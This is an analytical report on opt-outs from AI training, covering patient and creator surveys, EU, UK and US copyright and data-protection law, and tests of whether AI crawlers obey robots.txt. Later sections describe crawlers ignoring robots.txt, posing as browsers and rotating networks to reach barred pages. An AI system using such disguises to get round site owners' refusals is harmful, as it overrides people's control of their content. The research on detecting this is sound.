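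Patients who opt out after a scandal may be justified in objecting, because who holds a medical record affects what happens to it, and patients can't check what a company does with theirs. But a surge in opt-outs is better evidence of opposition to the organisations in the news than to research as such, so the number of opt-outs after a scandal overstates opposition to the uses that an opt-out covers.

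The surge also fades slowly, if at all. Once a patient has opted out, staying out is her default, and she is as likely to stick with it as with any other default. NHS Digital showed people possible reasons to opt back in. None appealed to them much, and a fifth said that none would change their minds. Some of those who opted out in 2021 are still angry, and others have probably forgotten about it. So even a deliberate opt-out is firm evidence only that the person objected when they made it.

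### Refusal as bargaining

Creators and publishers often refuse because they want better terms. Many news sites stopped blocking GPTBot after their owners signed licensing deals, so they had been objecting to unpaid use. For such owners, *d* may be close to 100% when an AI company offers nothing and much lower when it offers a fair fee.

Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey* reports on a poll by ALCS, a British society that collects licence fees for writers. Authors were not necessarily against AI training if they had given permission (91%), were paid fairly (96%) and were credited (87%). About 81% would welcome a collective licence. ALCS would presumably run such a licence, so it had an interest in the result. Still, few of these authors seem to regard training as wrong in itself.

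Other creators object in principle, and an opt-out doesn't distinguish them from those who are bargaining. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, by researchers at Sony AI, argues that a choice about training is too crude for what creators want, because they must either accept all future uses of the model or miss any benefit. It proposes that AI systems leave out a work or an artist's style by default, and check the owner's conditions each time a user asks for something based on it. An illustrator could then allow private use and forbid advertising. A song's singers, writer and producer may also disagree, and a yes-or-no signal records only the view of whoever controls the file.

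Terms can also change after someone agrees. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) reports interviews with creative workers, almost all of whom thought generative AI could not yet replace them. Many worried about later versions, and the paper concludes that asking for consent only once, at the start, could harm workers. Neither an agreement from 2023 nor an old opt-out is strong evidence of what someone would choose for a model built in 2026 or a new research programme.

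### What people say about opt-in and opt-out

In most surveys that ask people directly which rule they prefer, respondents favour opt-in, by wide margins among creators. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* describes a 2025 survey of 332 people in British fiction, 258 of them published novelists. Under an opt-out rule, 93% of the novelists said they would "probably" or "definitely" opt out, and 86% of all respondents preferred an opt-in rule with payment. If novelists followed through no more often than the two patient surveys imply, only about 21% would end up opted out, even if they all knew how. An official who saw only that figure might well conclude that most novelists were content.

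The British government's consultation on AI and copyright, which ran from December 2024 to February 2025, was even more lopsided. According to the UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025), 88% of the roughly 10,000 people and organisations who used the online form wanted AI companies to need a licence in all cases. Only 3% chose the government's own proposal, which would have allowed training unless the rightholder opted out. These percentages do not measure public opinion, since anyone could respond, most respondents came from the creative industries, and just under a third of all responses followed campaigners' templates. Most technology companies preferred the opt-out or a broader exception. The percentages do show how strongly organised creators opposed the plan, and the government dropped it as its preferred option in its *Report on Copyright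 and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Many creative respondents told the government that an opt-out would be impractical, which implies that *c* would be low. That may explain an apparent contradiction in the ALCS poll, where 72% of authors wanted to keep the right to opt out. Opting out of a collective licence takes a single decision, made with a body that already has the author's details and pays her if she stays in, whereas opting out of AI training means finding every copy of her work and every company that might train on it.

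There is less evidence from the general public. Interspace Music's *Nordic Digital Music Survey 2026* reports a YouGov poll for three music rights societies in which 77% of Nordic consumers thought that composers and songwriters should decide whether AI services train on their music. The poll doesn't show whether respondents favored an opt-in or an opt-out rule, because songwriters can decide under either.

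People are also wary about their own posts. noyb (2025), a privacy group that was preparing legal action against Meta, commissioned a survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany. Of these, 73% had heard of Meta's plans and about 40% remembered seeing its notice on Instagram or by email, but only 7% wanted Meta to use their data for AI training. The other 93% may include people who don't mind, though noyb presents the result as near-universal opposition. The 7% is better read as an estimate of *i*, the share who would agree if Meta had to ask. The matching *o* is the share who objected before the deadline, and users in neither group would have accepted whichever default Meta chose.

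## What the law makes of an opt-out

Whether an AI developer has to obey an opt-out depends mainly on where it copies the work. In the EU, a company may copy works for training unless the owner has opted out in a valid form, though courts still disagree about parts of that rule. In the UK, a company needs permission for commercial copying even if the owner has never opted out. In the US, a court may find the copying lawful even if the owner objected. In the EU and the UK, people have a separate right to object to the use of their personal data.

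### The EU rule

To train a model, a developer copies works onto its computers, and copying a protected work normally requires the rightholder's permission. The EU's 2019 copyright directive makes two exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines as "any automated analytical technique" for extracting information, such as patterns and trends, from digital text and data. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural institutions such as libraries mine works for scientific research, and rightholders cannot opt out of it. Article 4 lets anyone else, including a company, mine works for any purpose. It covers only works the miner can lawfully access, and it does not apply if the rightholder has "expressly reserved" the use "in an appropriate manner", for example by machine-readable means for online material.

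An illustrator who puts her drawings online without reserving her rights cannot use copyright to stop a company from copying them for data mining, though she can still stop it from printing them on mugs. If she reserves her rights, the company needs her permission to mine them, and she can refuse or charge for a licence.

The directive doesn't specify the exact form a reservation must take. Its preamble counts a website's terms and conditions among the machine-readable means, although most terms are written in ordinary prose, which few programs could interpret reliably in 2019.

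Since August 2025, Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has required providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including for identifying and respecting Article 4 reservations. According to the Act's preamble, this applies to any provider that offers a model in the EU, wherever it trained the model. The duty helps rightholders because the European Commission can enforce it. An illustrator who sues has to show that a particular company copied her drawings, whereas the Commission can ask the company how it finds and follows reservations in general.

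Providers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary and which the Commission has approved as adequate. In Measure 1.3, signatories commit to use crawlers that follow robots.txt and to "identify and comply with other appropriate machine-readable protocols" (quoted in a W3C presentation, 2025). The code doesn't list these protocols, and in December 2025 the Commission began a consultation to choose them (SCL, *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*, 2025).

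The Commission does not appear to have published a list yet. *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?*, by the picture agency association CEPIC, summarises the consultation, which evaluated seven protocols and found strong disagreement. Project DISCO, a blog run by a technology trade association, argued that only robots.txt was mature enough and that a legally required mix of tools would make the system unworkable. Relying on robots.txt alone would suit AI companies, which already have software for reading it, but would leave out photographers and illustrators whose work sits on sites they don't control. In its October 2026 response to a separate, wider consultation on copyright, Creative Commons complained that AI companies do not respect even existing tools such as robots.txt. A common robots.txt signal that four AI companies backed in November might settle part of the question, but it would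 not help people without a website.

### What counts as a valid reservation

The German photographer Robert Kneschke tested this question most thoroughly when he sued LAION, the non-profit behind the LAION-5B data set, over one photograph. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) reproduces the facts from a court press release. In the second half of 2021, LAION downloaded a preview of the picture from a stock photo agency's website. It used software to check whether the picture matched its caption, then kept the web address and the caption but not the picture. The agency's site prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like".

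In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court rejected the claim because LAION was a research organisation, so no reservation could have stopped it. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) notes that the judges also commented on Article 4, under which they thought the agency's clause might well have counted as machine-readable, because large language models can process ordinary prose.

The Hamburg Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025, and this time the judges ruled on Article 4 directly. They held that LAION could rely on that exception as well as the one for research. Under German law, a reservation for an online work is effective only in machine-readable form. The judges took this to mean that software must be able to interpret the reservation and exclude the work automatically. They applied this test to the technology of 2021 and found that Kneschke had not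 shown that software of that time could act on the agency's clause. The clause also didn't mention text and data mining, so a program would have had to work out whether it covered mining.

On this reasoning, the same sentence can be invalid in 2021 and valid a few years later. Open Future doubts that a court would reach the same result on identical facts from 2025. That seems right, at least for companies that build language models, since they could hardly argue that no software can read a website's terms. But LAION fairly argued in its defence that automated mining works only if software can find, understand and correctly classify a restriction. A model that reads millions of differently worded terms will miss some restrictions and find others that don't exist.

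The appeal court in Kneschke v. LAION rejected the opt-out because of its form, so it did not have to decide who may reserve rights for a photographer. According to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*, the clause was in the agency's terms of service and in its website's source code. Kneschke had not written it. The directive requires the rightholder to make the reservation. An agency that holds a licence to market a photograph has a good argument that it can reserve rights in it. A shop platform such as Shoptet usually owns no rights in its merchants' pictures, although its contract might authorise it to act for them. If courts demanded evidence of the owner's own decision, they could disregard most of the opt-outs that Lawenda counted on Czech websites.

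Kneschke appealed again, to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court for copyright cases, which heard the case on 3 September 2026. Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, an AFP report, describes the hearing. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that LAION had made a copy by downloading the picture, so the dispute is about whether an exception justified the copy. Kneschke's lawyer argued that checking one picture against one caption isn't data mining, which involves large amounts of data. LAION's lawyer called the check a textbook example of data mining because it produces information about whether the picture and caption match.

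The court has not yet ruled. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date of the court's decision. Koch said at the hearing that the judges must refer any open question about the directive to the EU's Court of Justice, so the December decision could be a referral that leaves the case undecided for much longer.

Courts in other countries have applied Article 4 differently:

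| Decision | Does a notice in ordinary prose count? |
|---|---|
| Hamburg Regional Court, September 2024 | Perhaps, because AI can now read it (a comment that did not decide the case) |
| Amsterdam District Court, late 2024 | Only if software can detect and process it in practice |
| Danish Maritime and Commercial Court, October 2025 | Yes, if it is on a public web page |
| Hamburg Higher Regional Court, December 2025 | Not in 2021 |

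The Dutch case, *DPG Media v HowardsHome*, and the Danish one, *BoligPortal v ReData*, did not involve AI training. In the Danish case, the website owner had put a notice in an online policy and, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *EU copyright law roundup*, did not need to repeat it in robots.txt. The law firm Garrigues warns that Article 4 cannot work across the whole EU market if each country interprets an appropriate reservation differently. Crawlers collect data across borders, so a cautious developer would have to follow the Danish rule everywhere, while a less cautious one could gamble that any lawsuit would be brought in Germany.

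In a dispute over what counts as text and data mining, the Budapest Court of Appeal included large-scale scraping and indexing of websites, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2025). If the EU court agreed, Article 4 would cover nearly all automated reading of the open web. A website that reserved all mining rights might then be refusing search engines as well as AI developers, and few owners want to refuse search engines.

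### Whether the exception covers training

An opt-out matters under EU law only if Article 4 would otherwise allow the use. If training a model is not text and data mining, developers need permission from every owner, including those who never opted out.

A court in Munich took roughly that view in November 2025, in a case that GEMA, which manages the rights of German songwriters, brought against OpenAI over song lyrics that its models had memorised. According to a summary in the state's case-law database, Bayern.Recht (2025), the exception covers copies made while assembling training data but not copies made during training, because the court reasoned that the latter do not serve only to prepare for mining. The database lists an appeal at the Munich Higher Regional Court. The IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don’t allow all unlicensed AI* (2025) similarly argues that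 no copyright exception covers the whole of AI development.

Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General at the Court of Justice, took a different view on 3 November 2026. Advocates General are independent advisers who propose a solution to a case before the judges decide it. His opinion concerned *Like Company v Google*, the first case about generative AI to reach the court. According to Luis Rijo's *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (2026), the Hungarian publisher Like Company complained that Google's Gemini chatbot copied its news articles. Its example was an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. When asked for a summary, Gemini described a pool and gave its dimensions, though the article had not mentioned a pool.

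The Budapest court that referred the case asked two questions about training. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Advocate General Szpunar advised the judges not to answer either, partly because Like Company had not shown that Google trained Gemini on its articles. The company also relied on a special EU right for press publishers that covers only the online use of their publications, and Szpunar does not consider training an online use.

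Szpunar gave his views on training anyway, in case the judges wanted them. He thinks Article 4 generally permits developers to train language models on protected works. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes two limits that he set. A developer must have lawful access, so it may not take works from pirate sites or get around technical protections. It must also respect opt-outs. Szpunar accepts robots.txt as a common way to opt out, and expressly accepts Google-Extended, which site owners use to refuse Gemini training. He would also accept a website's terms of use, provided that current crawlers can reliably understand them. This is close to the Hamburg appeal court's test, except that the court considered the technology of an earlier date.

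Publishers and developers have reason to be careful about relying on this part of the opinion, because an Advocate General's opinion does not bind the court, although the judges often follow it. Szpunar also warns in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that he sometimes gives "a provisional view only" on the hypothetical questions and may refine it in later cases. If the judges take his advice and decline to answer the training questions, they will probably say little about Article 4, and the answer would have to come from another case, possibly Kneschke's.

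Szpunar's main findings concern chatbots that fetch articles to answer questions. He thinks a chatbot can infringe a publisher's rights if it gets around a paywall or a block on scraping, or if its answer follows an article's wording so closely that nobody needs to read the original. Facts remain free to use. Google had argued that publishers who leave their articles open implicitly agree to let chatbots use them. Szpunar disagreed, partly because Google uses the same bots to collect pages for search and for its chatbot, so blocking them may affect how a site appears in search results.

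Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, thinks Szpunar did not follow this point through. Szpunar also claims that publishers are in "a strong bargaining position" because chatbots need their articles. Schrepel replies that a publisher that blocks Google may lose the search engine that brings most of its readers, while Google can get the news from another publisher. This objection is convincing for chatbot answers, at least for a single publisher, but weaker for training, because a publisher can refuse Gemini training through Google-Extended and, according to Google, keep its place in search. Schrepel also counts 34 assumptions about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source.

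### The United Kingdom

British copyright law has had a text and data mining exception since 2014, but it covers only non-commercial research. A company that copies protected works in the UK to train a commercial model needs permission or some other exception. An artist therefore doesn't have to opt out, and a line in robots.txt only restates what the law already implies.

This protects British artists less than it seems to, because most large developers can train elsewhere. The stock photo company Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, but dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in the UK. In November 2025 the High Court ruled that the finished model was not an infringing copy, since it does not store Getty's pictures. Getty later got permission to appeal.

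The government's consultation of December 2024 proposed a rule close to Article 4. The proposal would have let companies train commercial models on any work they could lawfully access unless the owner had reserved the rights, and would have required them to be more open about their training data. The government argued that the rule would give creators more control and developers more certainty. Many creators saw it as a loss, because those who did nothing would have gone from refusing commercial training to allowing it.

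The government received more than 11,500 responses, and hardly any of those who answered online supported the proposal. In March 2026, it said in a report required by Parliament that it no longer had a preferred option. The existing law stays in force for now.

### The United States

American law has no opt-out from AI training. Developers rely on fair use. To decide whether copying is fair, judges consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the developer copied, and the effect on the market for the work.

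A refusal counts for little in the fair use test. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), a music publisher had refused the rap group 2 Live Crew permission to parody the song "Oh, Pretty Woman", and the group released its version anyway. The Supreme Court held that the refusal did not weigh against fair use, because a fair use needs no permission. A refusal could still matter indirectly, because publishers that block crawlers and sell licences instead can argue that unpaid training harms a real market.

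Verfassungsblog (2025) reports that two lower courts have found AI training to be fair use. Both rulings came from California in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge did not extend fair use to the pirated books that Anthropic kept in a central library. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta largely because the plaintiffs presented too little evidence of market harm. Neither decision binds other courts, and similar lawsuits continue.

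Some publishers have also tried to give robots.txt legal force through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to circumvent a technical measure that effectively controls access to a protected work. Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI had done this by ignoring the publisher's robots.txt files. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed that claim, comparing robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass, which doesn't control access to a lawn. The comparison fits the protocol's own specification, which states that robots.txt rules are not a form of access authorisation. Paywalls and network blocks are more like access controls, so an American publisher that wants legal protection has good reason to use them in addition to robots.txt.

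American courts have also disagreed about what it means when an owner does not opt out. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a writer sued Google for showing stored copies of his web pages. The court found that he had implicitly licensed the copies, because he knew a simple tag would prevent them and chose not to use it. In *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), another court refused to infer a licence from the absence of a robots.txt block, because that would make copyright owners responsible for preventing infringement. The two rulings are consistent if the owner's knowledge is what matters. Field knew about the tag and wanted the copying to happen so that he could sue, which is not true of most people whose work ends up in training data.

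### The right to object to the use of personal data

If a newspaper prints a portrait of a woman, the photographer or the paper may be able to reserve the copyright. The woman has no say in that, but data protection law lets her object to the use of her personal data.

Developers that train on personal data in Europe usually rely on "legitimate interests" rather than consent. They must show that they have a lawful aim, that they need the data for it, and that people's interests do not outweigh it. People then have the right to object under Article 21 of the GDPR.

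Offering an opt-out can help a developer pass the test. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which represents the EU's national regulators, advised that developers could reduce the impact on people by giving them an unconditional opt-out before training begins. Such an opt-out goes further than Article 21, which requires people to give reasons. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop Meta from training on public posts, taking into account that users could object.

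An opt-out makes it easier for a company to use the data of everyone who does not opt out, including people who have never heard of the option. That is reasonable if the notice reaches nearly everyone and the form is easy to use. If the notice reaches only some people, the company gets the legal benefit of a choice that many never had. Regulators and judges therefore need to know how many people saw the notice.

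### What silence means under each rule

None of these laws treats silence as consent in the strict sense, yet some of them let a developer go ahead:

| Rule | If the owner or person does nothing | If they refuse |
|---|---|---|
| EU copyright, scientific research | Research organisations may copy | They may still copy |
| EU copyright, all other mining | Anyone with lawful access may copy | The developer needs permission, if the refusal is valid |
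| UK copyright, commercial training | The developer needs permission | The developer needs permission |
| US copyright | The developer may copy if the use is fair | The developer may copy if the use is fair |
| GDPR, legitimate interests | The developer may use the data if it passes the balancing test | It must stop unless it has compelling reasons |
| National data opt-out, England | NHS bodies may use the record for research and planning if they have a legal basis | They may not use confidential information, with exceptions, but may use de-identified records |

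The EU's rule for commercial mining relies most heavily on rights holders' silence, because it allows mining unless they opt out. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief funded by Meta, defends the rule as a compromise. Biga argues that requiring a licence for every item would create a major barrier to data for developers, while an unrestricted exception would take control away from creators. In his view, easier access for developers always means smaller direct benefits for data owners. He also points out that creators keep their rights over what a model produces, so they can sue if it reproduces their work.

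An illustrator can sue over a copy of her drawing, but copyright doesn't protect a style, so she usually can't sue over new pictures that compete with hers. She may therefore have control only when a developer copies her work for training.

Biga accepts that an opt-out works only if creators know which reservations are valid. In the EU they don't yet. Most people would think a photographer had refused clearly enough if his agency's terms of service forbade bots. Under the Danish ruling that would probably be a valid opt-out, but under the Hamburg ruling a company that copied his pictures in 2021 could ignore it.

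## Whether opted-out data stays out of training

A legally valid opt-out can still fail to keep an article out of a model's training data. In tests, the crawlers that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl use to collect training data obeyed robots.txt, so a publisher can probably stop them from copying new articles from its own site. Older articles and copies held elsewhere are much harder to keep out, and the publisher usually can't find out whether they were used.

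Suppose that a newspaper published an investigation in March 2022 and barred GPTBot and CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, in September 2023. The article could still reach a model or a chatbot's answers in five ways:

1. Someone copied it before September 2023.
2. Another website republished it.
3. A crawler that the newspaper had not named collected it.
4. An AI system fetched it to answer a question.
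5. A model had already learned from it.

### Tests of the training crawlers

Liu and colleagues put rules against AI crawlers on their own websites and observed how crawlers responded. GPTBot, ClaudeBot, CCBot and Meta-ExternalAgent, which all collect training data, followed the rules. Bytespider, run by TikTok's owner ByteDance, downloaded the file containing the rules but ignored them.

The results date from 2024, and a test like this recognises a crawler only by the name it gives. A company could send one crawler that obeys the file and another that poses as an ordinary browser, and only the obedient one would appear in the results. Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of something similar in August 2025. According to *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026), Cloudflare documented Perplexity using undeclared names and changing networks to fetch pages from sites that had barred its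 declared crawler. Cloudflare sells protection against such crawlers, so it had a commercial interest in the finding.

The evidence is fairly good for the best-known training crawlers and weak for the rest of the industry. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which some scrapers obeyed some rules in a robots.txt file and ignored others.

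### Copies made before the refusal

Common Crawl publishes its archive as dated snapshots, each holding the text of the pages that its crawler, CCBot, fetched in one crawl. The newspaper's 2023 block on CCBot kept its articles out of later snapshots, but the 2022 snapshots stayed online. A developer who trains on them in 2026 never contacts the newspaper's server, and so has no reason to read its robots.txt. The same is true of developers who train on older datasets drawn from the archive, such as C4.

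Developers check Spawning's registry just before downloading pictures, so they can leave out any that were opted out after the data set was compiled. Common Crawl's snapshots already contain the text, so nothing prompts developers to check again. They could look up each site's current robots.txt and drop pages from sites that now refuse, but that takes extra work and shrinks the data set.

A publisher can also ask Common Crawl to delete old copies. In November 2025 The Atlantic reported that Common Crawl had told publishers it was removing their articles, but that the articles were still in the archive. It also reported that the archive's public search tool showed no captures for some sites whose pages were still in it. Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, told the magazine that the archive's file format was meant to be immutable. Common Crawl denied having misled publishers.

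The design of Common Crawl's archive matters more to a newspaper than the dispute over what Common Crawl told publishers. If nobody can easily edit a snapshot, Common Crawl has to rebuild and republish files to remove a single article, and it still can't recall the copies that developers have already downloaded. At best, a removal request therefore keeps an article from future users of the archive.

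### Copies on other websites

The newspaper's robots.txt covers only its own site. A regional paper may have reprinted the investigation under licence, a news aggregator may have copied it, and a reader may have pasted it into a forum. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025), a legal paper, calls robots.txt "a leaky solution" because it prohibits only direct scraping, so a company can get the same text elsewhere.

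The other copies are quite likely open to AI crawlers, since many publishers and most ordinary websites don't bar any. A newspaper could require its licensing partners to refuse the same crawlers it refuses, but it can't require this of the forum.

Nobody seems to have measured how often opted-out articles enter training sets through copies on other sites. It probably happens more to widely syndicated news than to local reporting, which fewer sites copy. The EU's proposed registry could catch exact copies more easily than rewritten ones.

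### Crawlers that the newspaper did not name

The newspaper can't name a crawler it has never heard of. Even a full list of the AI companies' own crawlers may not be enough, because Liu and colleagues note that some developers rely on other organisations' crawlers.

Seiden and colleagues found a way to trace which crawlers supply data to which chatbots. They built 20 websites about invented people and companies, and each site showed every visiting crawler a different set of details. One crawler might read that Alice came from New York, and another that she came from Los Angeles. If a chatbot later described Alice as coming from Los Angeles, its information came from the second crawler. The sites had been online for two months when the researchers questioned 22 chatbots about them in March and April 2026, and 18 returned details that could be traced to a crawler.

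Ten of the 18 chatbots returned details that the sites had shown only to the crawlers of the search engines Google, Microsoft's Bing or Brave. Some of these chatbots, such as Google's Gemini, belong to the same company as the search engine. But Perplexity and Alibaba's Qwen also returned details shown to Google's crawler, an arrangement that neither had made public. Claude's answers came from Brave's crawler, a publicly known arrangement. A newspaper that barred every Anthropic crawler but allowed search engines could therefore still appear in Claude's answers.

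Six of the 18 returned details shown to visitors that identified themselves as ordinary browsers. Moonshot AI's Kimi seemed to rotate through many browser identities. Site owners can't block such a crawler by name without also blocking readers.

The researchers then took ten of the sites offline and added a rule against all crawlers to the other ten. One and two weeks later they questioned the chatbots again, and 12 of the 18 still returned content from both groups. Only Duck.ai, the assistant from the search company DuckDuckGo, stopped for both groups.

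This is strong evidence that refusing late doesn't clear stored copies, at least within two weeks. It is weaker evidence that chatbots disobey refusals, because the sites had been open for two months before they added the rule, and Seiden and colleagues did not test a site that refused from its first day. They studied pages that chatbots retrieve when asked, so their results do not show what any company trained on. They do show that AI companies often get a website's content through a search engine that the owner doesn't want to block, and companies could collect training data the same way.

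### Pages fetched to answer a question

Blocking GPTBot does not block ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for grounding. OpenAI says in its documentation that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, because a person started the request. PPC Land (2026) reports that OpenAI removed its earlier language about compliance in December 2025, that Perplexity takes the same position as OpenAI, and that Anthropic says all its bots follow robots.txt.

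In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) tested which companies check robots.txt. Between September and November 2026, they asked AI systems questions about test pages on two websites they ran and recorded every request the sites received. Anthropic's fetcher had requested robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. They saw no robots.txt requests from ChatGPT-User and none they could attribute to xAI, the maker of Grok. xAI's fetcher presented itself as a browser and sent a median of six requests per question, from more than a thousand networks.

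The test sites allowed every crawler, so the experiment could not detect violations. But it supports what the companies' documentation suggests, since a fetcher that never reads robots.txt is unlikely to follow it. Assistants from outside the big AI companies did no better in Liu and colleagues' earlier tests, where 20 of 23 never requested robots.txt and only one both requested and respected it.

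AI companies also keep copies of the pages they fetch. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI answered one customer's question from a page they had fetched for another. OpenAI kept such copies for about 30 minutes, and the other two for a day or more. In a test on about 90 frequently changing homepages, 7% of Anthropic's answers came from copies more than a week old. An article that the newspaper has withdrawn may therefore still appear in answers for as long as the AI company keeps its copy.

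A fetched page can also end up as training data. Liu and colleagues point out that if a company trains on its users' conversations, as OpenAI has done with ChatGPT's, an article quoted in a conversation could enter the training set. OpenAI also states that it may use one crawl for both search and training if a site allows both GPTBot and OpenAI's search crawler. A newspaper that allows only the search crawler has to trust OpenAI not to train on the pages it collects.

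### Traffic counts from firms with something to sell

Several companies count how often AI bots break the rules. They see far more traffic than academic researchers do, but they also sell blocking, licensing or analysis services.

TollBit (2025), which charges AI bots for access to publishers' pages, reported that the share of AI bot requests bypassing robots.txt rose from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 to 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025. Digiday gives TollBit's figure for the last quarter of 2025 as 30%, but press accounts of that quarter disagree, so the size of any further rise is uncertain.

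According to PPC Land, TollBit's report on the first half of 2026 covers only bots that fetch pages to answer questions. About 15% of them reached addresses that European sites had disallowed. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and the search company You.com's bot each did so on nearly half of the European sites that had barred them. TollBit counts every request to a disallowed address as a bypass, even if the company has announced that its bot doesn't follow robots.txt. This fairly measures whether publishers get what they asked for, but it doesn't show that companies are breaking their own promises.

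Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index*, by contrast, reports that bots follow robots.txt 98.5% of the time across more than 5,000 websites.

| Source | What it counts | Result | What the firm sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| TollBit, second quarter of 2025 | Requests by AI bots | 13.26% bypassed robots.txt | Paid access for bots |
| TollBit, first half of 2026 | AI bots that fetch pages for answers, on European sites | About 15% reached disallowed addresses | Paid access for bots |
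| Known Agents, 2026 | Bots of all kinds | 98.5% compliance | Automatic robots.txt files and bot analysis |

Each firm's result helps it sell its product, since publishers have more reason to charge bots if they ignore robots.txt, and more reason to buy a better robots.txt if bots follow it. Both results could still be right, because AI assistants make up only 3.8% of the bot visits that Known Agents records, while search engines and marketing tools make up more than 40%. Even widespread disobedience by assistants would barely lower average compliance.

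None of these counts isolates training crawlers, and none could show what a company does with a page after fetching it. But they suggest the question is becoming more pressing. The data firm 51Degrees recorded a rise of more than 60% in visits from AI bots in a year (Benjamin, 2026, *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic*). Training accounted for 52% of the crawler requests that Cloudflare could classify in June 2026, according to figures collected by Chowdhury. Mixed-purpose crawlers, such as Google's, made up more than a third.

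### Models that had already learned from the article

If a developer trained a model on the investigation in early 2023, the newspaper's refusal that September came too late to keep the investigation out of that model. Methods for removing data from a finished model are unreliable, so in practice the developer can leave the investigation out only when it trains its next model.

Whether a newspaper's robots.txt rule keeps an article out of the next model depends on how the developer builds its training set. If the developer crawls the web again, the rule will probably work. If it reuses a collection from 2022 that already contains the article, as it has good reason to do when the text is clean and sorted, the article will be in the next model's training data too, because robots.txt applies to fetching and reusing a stored collection involves no fetching. The law may or may not require the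 developer to go back and check, but a publisher could hardly raise the question without knowing which collection the developer had used.

The refusal works best for articles the newspaper publishes afterwards. Older snapshots and existing models don't contain them, so the remaining risks are republished copies, crawlers that robots.txt doesn't name, and pages fetched to answer users' questions. For the 2022 investigation, the greatest risk is probably an archived copy, which robots.txt can't remove.

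### The Stack, where outsiders can check

The Stack, a collection of computer code for training AI models, shows what an outsider needs to confirm that data was removed. BigCode, a research project led by the companies Hugging Face and ServiceNow, released it in 2022. Most of the code comes from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work.

A programmer can enter her GitHub username in a search tool called "Am I in The Stack?", which lists any of her projects that are in The Stack, BigCode's collection of code. To opt out, she files a public request from her GitHub account, which also shows that the account is hers. BigCode leaves her projects out of the next release. She can check this by searching again, or by downloading the new release and looking for her code.

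According to BigCode's 2024 paper on the second version of its code collection, programmers had until 20 November 2023 to opt out before BigCode trained its StarCoder2 models. BigCode then removed 1,561 of the more than 100 million projects in the collection. These belonged to 91 users and organisations, who have much better evidence of removal than a newspaper can get from a commercial developer.

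Developers can check whether their opted-out code has been removed because BigCode publishes the data, each file is linked to an account whose owner can opt it out, and each release has a date. Some of the same gaps remain, since a copy of a developer's code may stay in the dataset through someone else's project, and removing code from a new release does not change models trained on an earlier one. BigCode's terms require people who download The Stack to move to the newest version, but BigCode can't easily tell whether they do.

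A commercial developer would find it hard to copy this arrangement in full. Publishing a training set could expose the company to copyright claims, give its work to competitors and spread personal data. The company could keep the data private and offer a search tool like "Am I in The Stack?", which people can use without downloading the collection. Users would then have to trust that the company's tool searched all the training data.

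### Why outsiders usually cannot check

The newspaper's server records which crawlers fetched the article but not what they did with it. Chowdhury proposes a system in which crawlers sign their requests, declare a purpose and receive a signed receipt, but he acknowledges that this would prove only that the page was delivered. A company could still declare that it wanted a page for search and then train on it. Liu and colleagues likewise write that a site owner can "not enforce nor verify" AI companies' current promises not to train on pages collected for search.

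A model that reproduces long passages of the investigation word for word without searching the web has almost certainly been trained on a copy, much as OpenAI's models had memorised the song lyrics in the Munich case. But that doesn't show whether the copy came from the newspaper's site, an archive or a forum, or whether the company made it before the refusal. A model that can't reproduce the investigation may still have been trained on it, because models memorise only a small part of their data word for word.

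Seiden and colleagues suggest that the method they used for chatbots could help study training if it were run for longer and on a larger scale. A publisher could give each crawler a slightly different version of an unimportant detail, then ask later models about it with web search turned off. A match would point to the crawler that supplied the text. This would work only for articles published after the test began, and a detail that appears on one page might leave no trace in a model trained on trillions of words. Publishers would also have to be willing to give crawlers small inaccuracies.

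Insiders and courts can see more. A judge can order a company to hand over training data during a lawsuit, and a regulator can ask how it applies opt-outs. Other outsiders rarely get such access, though Spawning helped Stability AI remove registered images.

### Training-data summaries under the AI Act

Besides requiring a copyright policy, the EU's AI Act makes providers of general-purpose models publish a summary of the content they trained on. The European Commission issued a template for these summaries in July 2025. It asks providers to name the main public data sets they used and their own crawlers, and to say when they collected data. Providers must also list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content taken, though small companies can list fewer. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market in August 2025.

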